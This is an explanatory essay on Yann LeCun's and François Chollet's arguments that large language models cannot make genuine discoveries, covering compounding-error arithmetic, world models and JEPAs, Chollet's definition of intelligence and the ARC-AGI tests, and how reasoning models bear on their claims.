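# Yann LeCun and François Chollet on why LLMs cannot make genuine discoveries

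## What LeCun and Chollet deny, and what counts as a discovery

Yann LeCun and François Chollet are AI researchers who argue that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, retrieve what they have learned from human writing and cannot discover anything new. Much of the dispute is about a question that Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. Patel said that LLMs have memorised nearly the whole written record of human knowledge, and asked why they had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He argued that a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom, and would see a cure in that.

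Amodei agreed that there had been no big discoveries and put this down mainly to the models' level of skill, which he expected to rise as they grew. He admitted that he had no real answer to the harder part of the question, why their enormous memory had not already given them an advantage. The question was still open in February 2025, when the Marginal Revolution blog post *Dwarkesh’s Question* repeated it and added that Patel had heard no good answers. A month later the journalist Alex Kantrowitz put it to LeCun in Big Technology Podcast's *Why Can’t AI Make Its Own Discoveries?* LeCun answered "from AI yes", but not from large language models.

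LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). He left Meta after 12 years to start AMI Labs and raised a reported $1 billion for it (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). He is executive chairman of the company, which is building what he calls world models. Fortune (2025) describes these as systems that understand physics, keep a persistent memory and plan complex actions.

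Chollet created Keras, a software framework for building neural networks, and ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests as measuring how well a system generalises from a few examples to tasks it has not met. Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, founded ARC Prize, which runs the tests and pays for open solutions to them, and Ndea, a research company. Ndea's stated aim is AI capable of "true invention", as McKay reports in *François Chollet Launches Ndea, a New AI Lab Focused on AGI*. By August 2026, Ndea had given the ARC Prize foundation $2 million, according to AI Engineer.

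Both men therefore stand to gain if LLMs turn out to be fundamentally limited. But the timing is evidence against reading their views as salesmanship. LeCun answered Kantrowitz while he still worked for Meta, which planned to have a billion people using its own LLM assistant by the end of that year. Chollet introduced ARC-AGI in a 2019 paper, well before Ndea existed. A commercial stake could still make either of them slower to change his mind.

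### How an LLM works

An LLM reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To train one, developers have a neural network predict each token in an enormous quantity of text from the tokens before it. The network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which amounts to about 100,000 positive numbers that add up to one, as LeCun explained on the Big Technology Podcast. In symbols, it computes p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the probability of token xₜ given all the earlier ones. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, to make the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the whole training text as small as possible. Each term in the sum is close to zero when the network gives the true next token a probability near one, and it grows as that probability falls towards zero.

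The software produces text by picking a token from this distribution, adding it to the end of the input and running the network again for the next token. LeCun estimated that a typical LLM is trained on about 30 trillion tokens, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read at 12 hours a day.

The case for calling LLMs retrieval systems rests on their training objective, which favours whatever people would probably have written next. By that measure, an idea that contradicts all the textbooks is improbable. But this doesn't establish that LLMs can only retrieve, because training on likelihood alone can teach a model methods as well as memorised text. For example, predicting the last line of a calculation that appears nowhere else in the training text requires some way of doing the calculation. How widely those methods apply is an empirical question.

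Developers then train the network further. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation between LeCun and the Google executive James Manyika, describes the main techniques. In one, experts write good answers and the network learns to imitate those answers. In another, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the LLM produces many outputs, people rate them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make outputs like the highly rated ones more likely. When the output is a program or a mathematical proof, a computer can run the program or check the proof, so no human rater is needed.

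Whether a model is trained on human ratings or automatic checks matters a good deal for discovery. Human raters reward what they recognise as good, which keeps the model close to accepted opinion. A proof checker accepts any valid proof, including one no person has thought of, so training against it can in principle reinforce steps that were rare or absent in the original training text.

Reasoning models are produced by this last kind of training. Before answering, a reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called its "chain of thought", whereas a plain LLM starts its answer immediately. Reinforcement learning has made the model more likely to write the kinds of steps that ended in correct answers. The network runs once for every token, so a longer chain also uses more computation. Some systems also generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose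 the best.

In March 2025, Kantrowitz asked LeCun whether reasoning models made a difference. LeCun said that writing out more tokens works to some extent but is "very limited" and isn't real reasoning, so his denial did cover reasoning models. But some of his wording could be read to exclude them. In the same interview he said that LLMs "in their purest form" cannot invent, and he told Manyika that systems that generate many candidates and select among them are "no longer pure LLMs". If the claim were only about pure LLMs, a discovery by a reasoning model could never count against it, and the claim would have little to do with the systems people now use. In ordinary usage a reasoning model is an LLM with further training, and the claim is interesting only if it applies to reasoning models too.

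### Retrieving, solving and asking

LeCun told Kantrowitz that scientific work draws on different abilities that do not always occur in the same person. Some people have a very good memory and can recall that a textbook from a century ago solved a similar equation. Others can find a new solution to a problem they are given. The rarest ability, and in his view the most difficult part of research, is asking the right question or framing a problem in a way that gives new insight. He said LLMs are really good at retrieval, not good at solving new problems, and "not good at all" at asking the right questions. He expected future AI systems to eventually solve new problems and ask the right questions, but thought the second would take considerably longer.

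These abilities (retrieve, solve, ask) give a usable scale for the phrase "genuine discovery", provided that the boundaries between them are clear.

When an LLM solves a school problem about fractions with numbers it has never seen, Chollet would still call this retrieval, even though the text it produces is new. As Chollet explained to Patel in *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, an LLM stores many solution templates, fetches the one that fits and puts in the new values. He reserves the word "solving" for cases where no stored template fits and the system has to build a new one from pieces of the old. Chollet denies that LLMs can solve problems in this sense, while LeCun's denial also covers asking questions.

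"New" also has two meanings. A problem can be new to the system, meaning nothing like it was in the training data, or its solution can be new to everybody. Chollet's puzzles are new only in the first sense. A person can solve one in minutes, and nobody would call the answer a discovery. Patel was asking for something new in the second sense. A discovery at the level of solving is therefore a correct and previously unknown answer to a problem that somebody else posed. This kind of discovery is also the easiest to verify, because the problem includes the conditions a solution must satisfy.

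Patel's medical example falls between solving a problem and posing one. The facts are all in the literature, so a model can retrieve them, and once a researcher asks whether any known substance acts on a given symptom, the rest is a posed problem. But Patel expected the system to notice the connection without being asked. The writer at Marginal Revolution had joked in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them". A chatbot does nothing until a user types something, so the absence of spontaneous discoveries before 2025 was partly due to how people used these systems, and it is poor evidence of what they could have found if set to work.

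### Wolf's harder test

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, judged the capacity for discovery entirely by the ability to ask questions. His March 2025 essay, *The Einstein AI model*, responded to Amodei's prediction that AI would soon compress a century of scientific progress into five or ten years. Wolf expected "a country of yes-men on servers" instead. He drew on his own career. He had been a straight-A student who could guess exam questions in advance, but as a PhD student he turned out to be a mediocre researcher, unable to invent anything that wasn't already in a book. He concluded that Einstein was not just a scaled-up good student, and that an "Einstein in a data center" would have to ask questions nobody else had thought of or dared to ask.

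Wolf's examples are Copernicus, who put the Sun at the centre against everything in his "training dataset", and the researchers who turned CRISPR, long known as part of the bacterial immune system, into a gene-editing tool. Wolf counts one or two shifts of this size a year. The usual AI benchmarks cannot detect the ability to make them, because even the hardest consist of closed questions with known answers. Wolf suggested testing whether a model would begin to generate the right questions about a recent discovery missing from its training data, but conceded that this is difficult when the data include almost everything.

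In a postscript to the essay, Wolf made the standard stricter. He was "quite convinced" that AI would soon produce a mathematical proof more elegant than the best human ones, but said this would not qualify. Many people had offered move 37, a famous surprise move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as evidence that AI had already reached Einstein's level. Wolf thought that move, too, was just an excellent answer to a question already defined by the rules of the game. For him, the equivalent of Einstein would be to invent Go, or in mathematics to connect two unrelated fields and so open a new one. Nolan (2025) reported in *AI is more likely to create a generation of ‘yes-men on servers’* that Wolf was still making this case that June.

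When Kantrowitz read out Wolf's central passage and asked whether LLMs could learn to do what it described, LeCun said no, "not in the current form". He said a system that could do it might include an LLM as one component to turn thoughts into language, much as a small region of the brain produces speech.

Wolf stated the test before the results came in, so nobody can accuse Wolf of changing it in response to them. Its weakness is that nearly all working scientists would fail it, including Wolf, by Wolf's own account. Patel had asked why LLMs do not do what a moderately intelligent person with a vast memory would do, and an LLM could do that many times without making a discovery comparable to Copernicus's. The claim that LLMs "cannot make discoveries" is much stronger if it means that they cannot solve open problems than if it means that they cannot start scientific revolutions.

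The ability to ask questions is also hard to test in practice, because people usually choose what AI systems work on. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), on the mathematical results of that November, notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. LeCun expects this to last even if AI systems become better than people at solving individual problems. "We will still tell them what to work on", he told Manyika, because the purpose of the tools is to help us. His point is about who is in charge, and it would also apply to a machine that had excellent questions of its own. The fact that humans pose the problems therefore does not show that LLMs are unable to pose them.

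### Discovery and human-level intelligence

LeCun also told Kantrowitz that scaling up LLMs will not lead to human-level AI, "absolutely no way". This claim is easily confused with the one about invention, but the reasons for it are broader. LeCun listed four things that an intelligent system needs and LLMs lack: an understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. People learn to drive with 20 or 30 hours of practice, and LeCun wants to know what kind of system could do the same. Chollet likewise told Patel that larger LLMs gain skill without gaining intelligence. Neither man doubts that machines can reach human-level intelligence another way, and LeCun told Manyika that they will one day match humans in every domain, including science.

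LLMs could make discoveries even if they cannot reach human-level intelligence. Mathematics consists of text and symbols, and a computer can check the results. An LLM might settle open problems in mathematics and still be unable to drive a car after 30 hours of practice, or to remember next month what it learned today.

The reverse is also possible, depending on what "human-level" means. Most people never make a scientific discovery, so an LLM could match a typical adult at almost everything and never find anything new. LeCun uses the term more strictly, for systems with all the capabilities of humans. Some humans do make discoveries, so a system that could not would fall short of his definition.

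The two claims also call for different evidence. The claim that LLMs cannot solve new problems is universal, so one clear counterexample would refute it. A candidate is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge found with Anthropic's model Claude, which Williams describes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). No single proof could settle whether scaled-up LLMs will match people in all abilities, since that depends on the abilities LLMs still lack.

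## LeCun's argument: prediction of text, missing search and world models

LeCun has several separate reasons for thinking that LLMs cannot invent, and some are much better than others. The best known is a piece of arithmetic from his talks of 2023. Suppose that every token an LLM writes has the same probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, whatever came before it, and that the model can never find its way back. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

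P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, a 100-token answer is correct about 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer about 0.004% of the time. The chance of a correct answer halves roughly every 70 tokens (Miranda, 2026, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*), or every 700 if e is ten times smaller. Better training can reduce e, but not to zero. LeCun concluded that nobody can make autoregressive (token-by-token) LLMs factual, according to *Objective-Driven AI*, a listener's notes on one of the 2023 keynotes.

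### Do errors compound?

The algebra is correct, so any objection must be to the assumptions. In a 2024 Lex Fridman Podcast interview, published as *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption", but he still concluded that errors accumulate exponentially. Fridman asked whether a model might return to the truth, since the training text presumably contains a lot of it. LeCun thought not. He said developers can fine-tune a model on perhaps 80% of what people ask, but the remaining prompts are far too numerous to cover.

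In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the assumptions. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Without a chain of thought, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes by turn 15. When the researchers planted more wrong totals in the models' earlier answers, the models made more new mistakes. Errors were therefore not independent, and for these models the dependence made results worse than LeCun's formula implies. Larger models were no less susceptible.

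Earlier mistakes did not affect reasoning models, which could also carry out far more steps in one go. GPT-5 completed over 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without a chain of thought, while R1, the same company's reasoning model, managed more than 100.

Errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly over tokens. In *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues argue that most tokens follow easily from grammar and nearby text, and that only 5% to 10% depend on anything further back. If 90 tokens in a 1,000-token answer each carry a 1% risk of error and the rest carry almost none, the whole answer is correct about 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token carried a 1% risk. They built their model from other people's results and have not fitted it to data.

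Even where errors do compound, a system can correct them. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had LLMs solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves (2²⁰ − 1). Their system asks an LLM for each move separately and repeats the question until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If an LLM gets a move right with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, the vote picks the right move with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). For p = 0.99 and k = 4, the vote fails about once in 100 million moves, so the full solution would succeed about 99% of the time. Voting works because the errors in repeated samples are largely independent, which LeCun's argument also assumes. But the designers had already divided the puzzle into single moves and told the system how to proceed, so the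 LLMs were carrying out a given method rather than inventing one.

Longer, more realistic tasks show a similar pattern. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. A GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures came from random slips at a constant rate, tasks of similar length would have similar success rates.

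The philosopher Toby Ord had proposed that AI agents fail at a constant rate, but withdrew the idea in February 2026 after Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord writes that the risk of failure falls the longer an agent has been working. On Hamilton's fitted curve, an agent that completes half of all tasks of a given length would complete about 6% of tasks ten times as long, compared with 0.1% under a constant failure rate and about 20% on the curve for humans. Agents therefore lose reliability faster than people as tasks get longer, but much more slowly than a constant failure rate would imply.

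Reliability matters less for discovery than for a chatbot, because one correct answer is enough if something can pick it out from the wrong ones. At e = 0.01, a 1,000-token proof would be correct about once in 23,000 attempts, and a proof checker would find it. At 10,000 tokens the odds are about 2 in 10⁴⁴, so sampling alone is hopeless and the model has to repair mistakes as it goes. Miranda points out that a checker makes this possible too, by rejecting a bad step so the model can go back and try another.

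The compounding-error argument therefore fails as a general proof that LLMs cannot produce long, correct work. It also has little bearing on whether they can think of anything new. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) distinguishes between a model's failure to carry out a plan, which snowballing errors can explain, and a failure to learn to plan in the first place.

### What a four-year-old has seen

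LeCun's argument from data compares an LLM's reading with a child's eyesight. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he put the training text of an LLM at 10¹³ tokens of about two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes per second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

By this count, the child has taken in more than 50 times as much data as the LLM. However, the optic nerve figure is doubtful. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* cites another estimate of about 2 megabytes per second, which lowers the child's total to 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes. LeCun's later figure of 30 trillion tokens raises the LLM's total to 6 × 10¹³ bytes. With both changes, the child's total is about twice the LLM's.

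Bytes are a poor measure of how much anyone learns, though, because most of what reaches the eye in one second repeats what reached it the second before. When Fridman objected that language is already compressed, LeCun agreed, but argued that a system that learns by prediction needs redundancy to find structure, and that text has too little. He also thinks that most of what babies learn about how objects behave never gets written down, because everybody already knows it.

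This is a reasonable explanation of why an LLM might be bad at loading a dishwasher, but a much weaker argument about discovery. LeCun often says that cats and dogs understand the world better than any LLM, but they don't make scientific discoveries, so rich sensory experience is clearly not sufficient. Whether it is necessary depends on the field. Someone designing a new physical experiment may well draw on a feel for how objects behave, but a number theorist works on objects nobody has seen, and the definitions and known results are all available in text.

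### Search, and the trouble with "pure"

LeCun's argument about search bears more directly on discovery. In classical AI, reasoning means going through a space of possible solutions until one passes a check. A route planner, for example, needs a part that proposes routes and a part that measures them. LeCun told Manyika that a pure LLM does no such search. He had described one symptom of this on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he said that an LLM spends the same amount of computation on every token. A question with a one-word answer therefore gets the same amount of computation whether it is easy, hard or impossible to decide.

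Reasoning models largely remove that symptom, because they can write 50 tokens on an easy problem and 50,000 on a hard one. In 2024, LeCun expected systems that plan their answers to appear within a few years, but he thought their blueprint would be "extremely different" from autoregressive LLMs. The reasoning models that companies began to release later that year still write one token at a time.

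In March 2025 LeCun gave chain of thought some credit, but he was less impressed by systems that sample many answers and have a second system choose among them. On the Big Technology Podcast he compared this to writing a program by generating instructions more or less at random and testing the results until one runs. He said people do not reason by writing out one complete solution after another. For example, he said, they can imagine turning a cube by 90 degrees and tell at once that it will look the same, without putting anything into words.

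Sampling from an LLM is far from random, however. The model has learned which steps are likely to be useful, so it tries those more often. LeCun approves of the same arrangement in chess and Go programs, where one network suggests moves and another judges positions. This kind of guided search can also help LLMs a great deal. Arbuzov and colleagues cite an experiment on the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4 solved 4% of the puzzles in the ordinary way and 74% when it explored a tree of partial solutions. The search was over text, and the model was unchanged.

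LeCun told Manyika that such generate-and-select systems are "no longer pure LLMs", but that description does not apply to a model that writes a single chain of thought, because it has no second network to choose among candidates. If such a model solved an open problem that way, the result would refute even the narrow claim about pure LLMs. If a system instead sampled thousands of proofs and a checker picked out the valid one, LeCun could fairly answer that he had always said search was necessary.

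That answer would not defend the rest of his position. In the same conversation, LeCun tells Manyika that the search should take place in an abstract, continuous space, not in tokens or language. A major discovery made by searching over text would count against this view and against his advice to researchers interested in human-level AI to abandon generative models.

### World models and the right abstraction

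What LeCun wants instead is a system that searches with the help of a world model. Such a model takes the state of the world at time t and an action that the system is considering, and predicts the state that would follow:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

To plan, the system imagines a sequence of actions, applies f repeatedly to predict where they lead, and measures how far the final state is from the goal. It then adjusts the actions to reduce that distance, and acts only once it has found a good sequence. Engineers have planned rocket trajectories this way since the 1960s, using equations people wrote. LeCun wants machines to learn f from observation instead. A system with an accurate f could handle a situation it had never met, because it would work out a plan rather than recall one.

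LeCun sees science in the same terms. A theory is a model that predicts what an intervention will do, and an experiment checks the prediction. He also suggests that a machine could choose its own questions by estimating how reliable its predictions are and trying the actions with the least certain results. He says babies of about eight months do something like this when they throw one toy after another off a high chair and watch them fall.

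The difficulty is learning f from raw data. An LLM can assign a probability to every possible next token because the vocabulary is finite. Nobody knows how to do this usefully for every possible next frame of a video. When a camera pans across a room, a model may predict a wall, but not the pattern of the carpet. LeCun and his colleagues at Meta spent about ten years trying to learn good representations of images by predicting pixels, and he calls the attempt a failure.

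His solution is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns each input into a list of numbers called its representation. A second network, the predictor, predicts the representation of one input, such as a complete video, from that of a related input, such as the same video with parts hidden. The error is the difference between the predicted and actual representations, so the encoder can drop the carpet pattern and keep the wall.

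This freedom creates a problem known as collapse. If the encoder outputs the same numbers for every input, every prediction is perfect but the system has learned nothing. One remedy is to also train the system on pairs of unrelated inputs and push their representations apart. Another is to add a condition to the training objective, for example that the numbers must vary across inputs and not duplicate one another.

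LeCun thinks scientists do something similar. Seen from the Earth, some planets appear to stop and move backwards across the sky. Once astronomers described these motions from the Sun, it became obvious that the reversals appear because the Earth sometimes overtakes another planet on its orbit. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P and volume V of a gas to its temperature T and amount n (R is a constant). Anyone can use it because it ignores the position and speed of each molecule. For LeCun, finding what to keep and what to ignore is "at the root of science".

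The planetary example also reveals a gap in LeCun's account. He says astronomers could predict the planets quite well before they put the Sun at the centre. Training a system only to predict accurately would therefore have done little to change its representation. The training would also have to favour simple explanations, or emphasise cases that the old scheme handled badly. And LeCun concedes that language is already abstract to some degree, which is why predicting words works at all. An LLM starts from the abstractions that people have put into words, and LeCun has not shown that it cannot combine them into new ones.

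LeCun's own programme was also incomplete in 2024. A person travelling from New York to Paris plans at several levels, from catching a plane down to getting out of a chair. LeCun said nobody knew how to train a system to learn those levels for itself.

### The October 2026 paper

On 29 October 2026, LeCun and Randall Balestriero, who both work at AMI Labs as well as at universities, posted a paper comparing a small JEPA with much larger LLMs. The paper is about other researchers' observation that language models and vision models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even though one kind learns from text and the other from images. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d’un LLM*, quotes an AI influencer who responded to the paper with "Yann LeCun was right" (in French).

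Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, trained a text encoder with 109 million parameters on texts that accompany 940 million web images, without the images themselves. The encoder learned to give similar representations to different descriptions of the same image, and so to represent the scene rather than the wording. To test it, the researchers took 1,024 captions with their images and used the encoder to find the ten nearest neighbours of each caption. They did the same for each image with DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, and measured the overlap between the two lists. The overlap expected by chance is about 0.01.

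| Text model | Parameters | Overlap with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA, descriptions of the same image | 109 million | 0.184 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 0.154 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 0.151 |
| Next-token prediction on the JEPA's texts | 109 million | 0.111 |

The JEPA was trained on 116 billion tokens, against at least 15 trillion for the two large LLMs. It also led when the researchers replaced DINOv2 with other vision models. In another comparison, a JEPA needed 21.6 million training samples to reach the score that a next-token model had after 900 million, or 42 times fewer. The true ratio could be smaller, because the researchers did not score the next-token model before 900 million samples.

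The comparison with the large LLMs has a more serious weakness, because an image-captioning model wrote two of the three texts for each image, so information from images entered the training data. In a smaller trial, Balestriero and LeCun replaced those captions with paraphrases written without access to the images, and the overlap fell from 0.107 to 0.060. The comparison with next-token prediction is fairer because both models learned from identical texts, although the researchers tuned the training settings only for the JEPA.

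The result supports LeCun's view that predicting the next token is an inefficient way to learn what text and images have in common. It is not evidence about discovery, because the encoder did not solve problems or plan actions. The paper's mathematical analysis explicitly excludes JEPAs that predict the effect of an action, the kind LeCun needs for a world model. Its comparisons also do not include any of the reasoning models of 2026. Representing a scene much as a vision model does might help a robot in a kitchen, but it is hard to see why it would help prove a theorem.

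### What LeCun predicted

LeCun's conclusion changed little between 2023 and 2025. In October 2023, he wrote on Twitter that autoregressive LLMs had "very limited reasoning and planning abilities" and that more size and data would not fix this (LeCun, 2023). In 2024 he said that they "certainly can't plan". In September 2025, well after reasoning models had appeared, he still wrote in his slides for a seminar at New York University that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. But when Manyika asked him to name the limitations of LLMs, he talked about unpredictable detail, the lack of a world model and the endless variety of questions that training cannot cover, and did not mention compounding error.

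In March 2025, LeCun made the prediction most open to being proved wrong. He told the Big Technology Podcast that scaling up LLMs would not produce human-level AI within the next two years (by March 2027), and dismissed the idea of a "country of geniuses" in a data centre as "complete BS". He expected instead systems that would feel like having someone with a PhD at your side, but would really be an enormous memory with good retrieval, unable to "invent solutions to new problems".

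## Chollet's argument: intelligence as efficient learning, and the ARC-AGI tests

LeCun objects to what LLMs learn to predict. Chollet objects to how people judge what they have learned. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a task is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer with enough data can "buy" almost any amount of it. He defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains for the knowledge it starts with and the experience it needs. Leaving aside some weights, each task contributes

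(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

and the intelligence of the system is the average over a chosen range of tasks.

Priors are the part of the solution that the system contains before it starts learning the task. Experience is the relevant new information it takes in while learning, so repetition doesn't count once the system has learned what is being repeated. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the full solution that is still missing even with the shortest program that handles all the practice examples and whatever the developers built into the system. A system that could do the task from the start therefore scores close to zero, however well it performs.

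Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 1 on a task of difficulty 1, and both start with priors of 1, in arbitrary units. The first needs 1 unit of experience and scores 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. The second needs 99 units and scores 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01. A test of final skill alone would not distinguish them, but by Chollet's measure the first is 50 times as intelligent. For the same reason, he thinks chess skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must be good at learning, whereas a program may play well because its designers put the skill there.

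Chollet's measure can't give real systems exact scores, because he defines its quantities through algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, and no general procedure can compute that length. He also did not claim that his definition was the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts that this efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence.

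Chollet's definition allows for an inefficient learner that makes discoveries. A system that needed the whole internet to prove one new theorem would score badly but would still have proved it. To conclude that inefficient learners can't make discoveries, Chollet needs another premise. He gave it in his June 2024 debate with Patel, arguing that the space of possible tasks is infinite and the world keeps changing, so no amount of training can cover everything a system will meet.

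### A puzzle from ARC-AGI-1

Chollet designed ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, as a test on which developers could not raise a system's score simply by giving it more training data or built-in knowledge. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of small input and output grids, with cells in up to ten colours. The solver has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output and apply it to a new input. It must choose the size of the output grid and get every cell right within three attempts.

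The software developer Simon Willison (2024) describes a puzzle whose grids contain single blue squares and some rectangles. A solver first has to see the rectangles as objects rather than unrelated cells. Comparing inputs with outputs then suggests a rule: draw a line between the blue squares, and turn any rectangle it crosses blue. The solver then has to apply the rule to the test grid, where the squares and rectangles are in new places.

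The puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from early childhood. It includes knowing that objects hold together and persist when covered, that agents pursue goals, and that things can be counted. It also includes basic geometry, such as lines, symmetry and being inside something. No puzzle needs language or facts about the world. Chollet told Patel that average people had scored about 85%, though Patel doubted that the online workers tested were typical.

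The design holds experience fixed at a few examples. Chollet also kept 200 of the original 1,000 puzzles private, so developers could not build in the answers. If that works, skill on the test is a fair indicator of intelligence in his sense.

### Templates and recombination

LLMs did badly on ARC in 2024. Chollet's explanation was that an LLM is an "interpolative memory", a curve fitted to its training data that can also give answers between the points it has seen. He argued that scaling it up adds templates, which increases its skill but not its intelligence. His example was the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. He said LLMs could manage shifts of three or five, which are common in online examples, but failed at nine. A system that had worked out the general method would handle every shift equally well.

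Chollet thinks novelty arises from recombining what one already knows, and he faulted LLMs for doing this poorly when a new task arrived. People often summarise his view as the claim that LLMs merely recombine what they know, which gets it nearly backwards. Solving a problem, in his sense, means building something new from old pieces, and he told Patel that memory has to supply them. His 2019 sketch of a machine that could solve ARC also relied on recombining subprograms from earlier puzzles. He even agreed that interpolation can be creative.

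Patel mainly objected that more training might itself produce the ability to learn. Larger models could do school mathematics that smaller ones could not, and seemed to pick up more general patterns. Google's Gemini 1.5 could translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers when given a dictionary and a grammar book in its prompt. Patel said that he, by contrast, could not learn to form Spanish sentences from a dictionary.

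Chollet assumed that Gemini had found a suitable template in its vast training data. He added that if Patel were right, LLMs would do well on ARC, because its puzzles are simple and need very little knowledge. The template explanation is hard to test, since a critic can attribute any success to a hidden template. ARC scores do provide a proper test, and Chollet's case came to depend heavily on them.

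Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that an LLM would reach 80% within a year. When Patel asked whether such a score would put AI on track for artificial general intelligence (AGI), Chollet answered "Quite possibly, yes", as long as nobody had trained the model on material meant to anticipate the hidden puzzles.

### What o3 changed

Six months later, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within ARC Prize's $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024. In a statement that Willison quotes, Chollet called the result "surprising and important". He wrote that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way "never seen before in the GPT-family models", and that everyone's intuitions about AI would have to change. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, which Chollet's 2019 rules allow.

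This was a substantial concession, because he had told Patel he would change his mind about LLMs if they could adapt to truly new tasks. But he did not concede that o3 was AGI. In ARC Prize's announcement of the result, Chollet pointed out that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles, and he thought its score might fall below 30% on the next version of the test.

Chollet's 2019 formula does not account for the cost of o3's higher score, because it counts information and not computation, although he listed computation among the things a later version might include. ARC Prize now plots scores against cost, and its *Leaderboard* describes true intelligence as solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems with similar accuracy differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. But a system that finds a rule from three examples after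 a very long search has still learned from little experience, which is what the original definition rewards.

According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, Chollet in 2025 attributed the progress to test-time adaptation, a method that arrived in 2024 and in which a system changes its behaviour to fit a new problem while working on it. He pointed out that even GPT-4.5, a very large model, lagged far behind people on ARC.

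He had already described an early case to Patel. Jack Cole's model, with only 240 million parameters, had scored 35% on ARC after training on millions of generated puzzles. For each test puzzle, Cole trained the model a little further on that puzzle's own examples. Chollet said the score was 1% or 2% without this step. Patel replied that advocates of scaling expected to add something like this to large models quite easily. Chollet answered that it was "the important part". Both had a point, since size alone had not solved ARC, but developers did manage to add something like Cole's extra step to LLMs.

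Chollet still wrote in the abstract of a 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". His preferred route combines deep learning with program synthesis, the search for a short program that explains the given examples. Program synthesis is attractive because a computer can run each candidate program on the examples and reject it if any cell is wrong. But with 100 basic operations there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of ten steps, far too many to try. A neural network can help by guessing which operations look promising. Chollet thinks mathematicians work in a similar way, searching through possible steps with an intuition formed by proofs they have seen.

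### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grid format, but its puzzles more often require several rules at once. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that o3 scored 3% in May 2025. The best entry in that year's competition reached 24% on the private puzzles, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to an ARC Prize result quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

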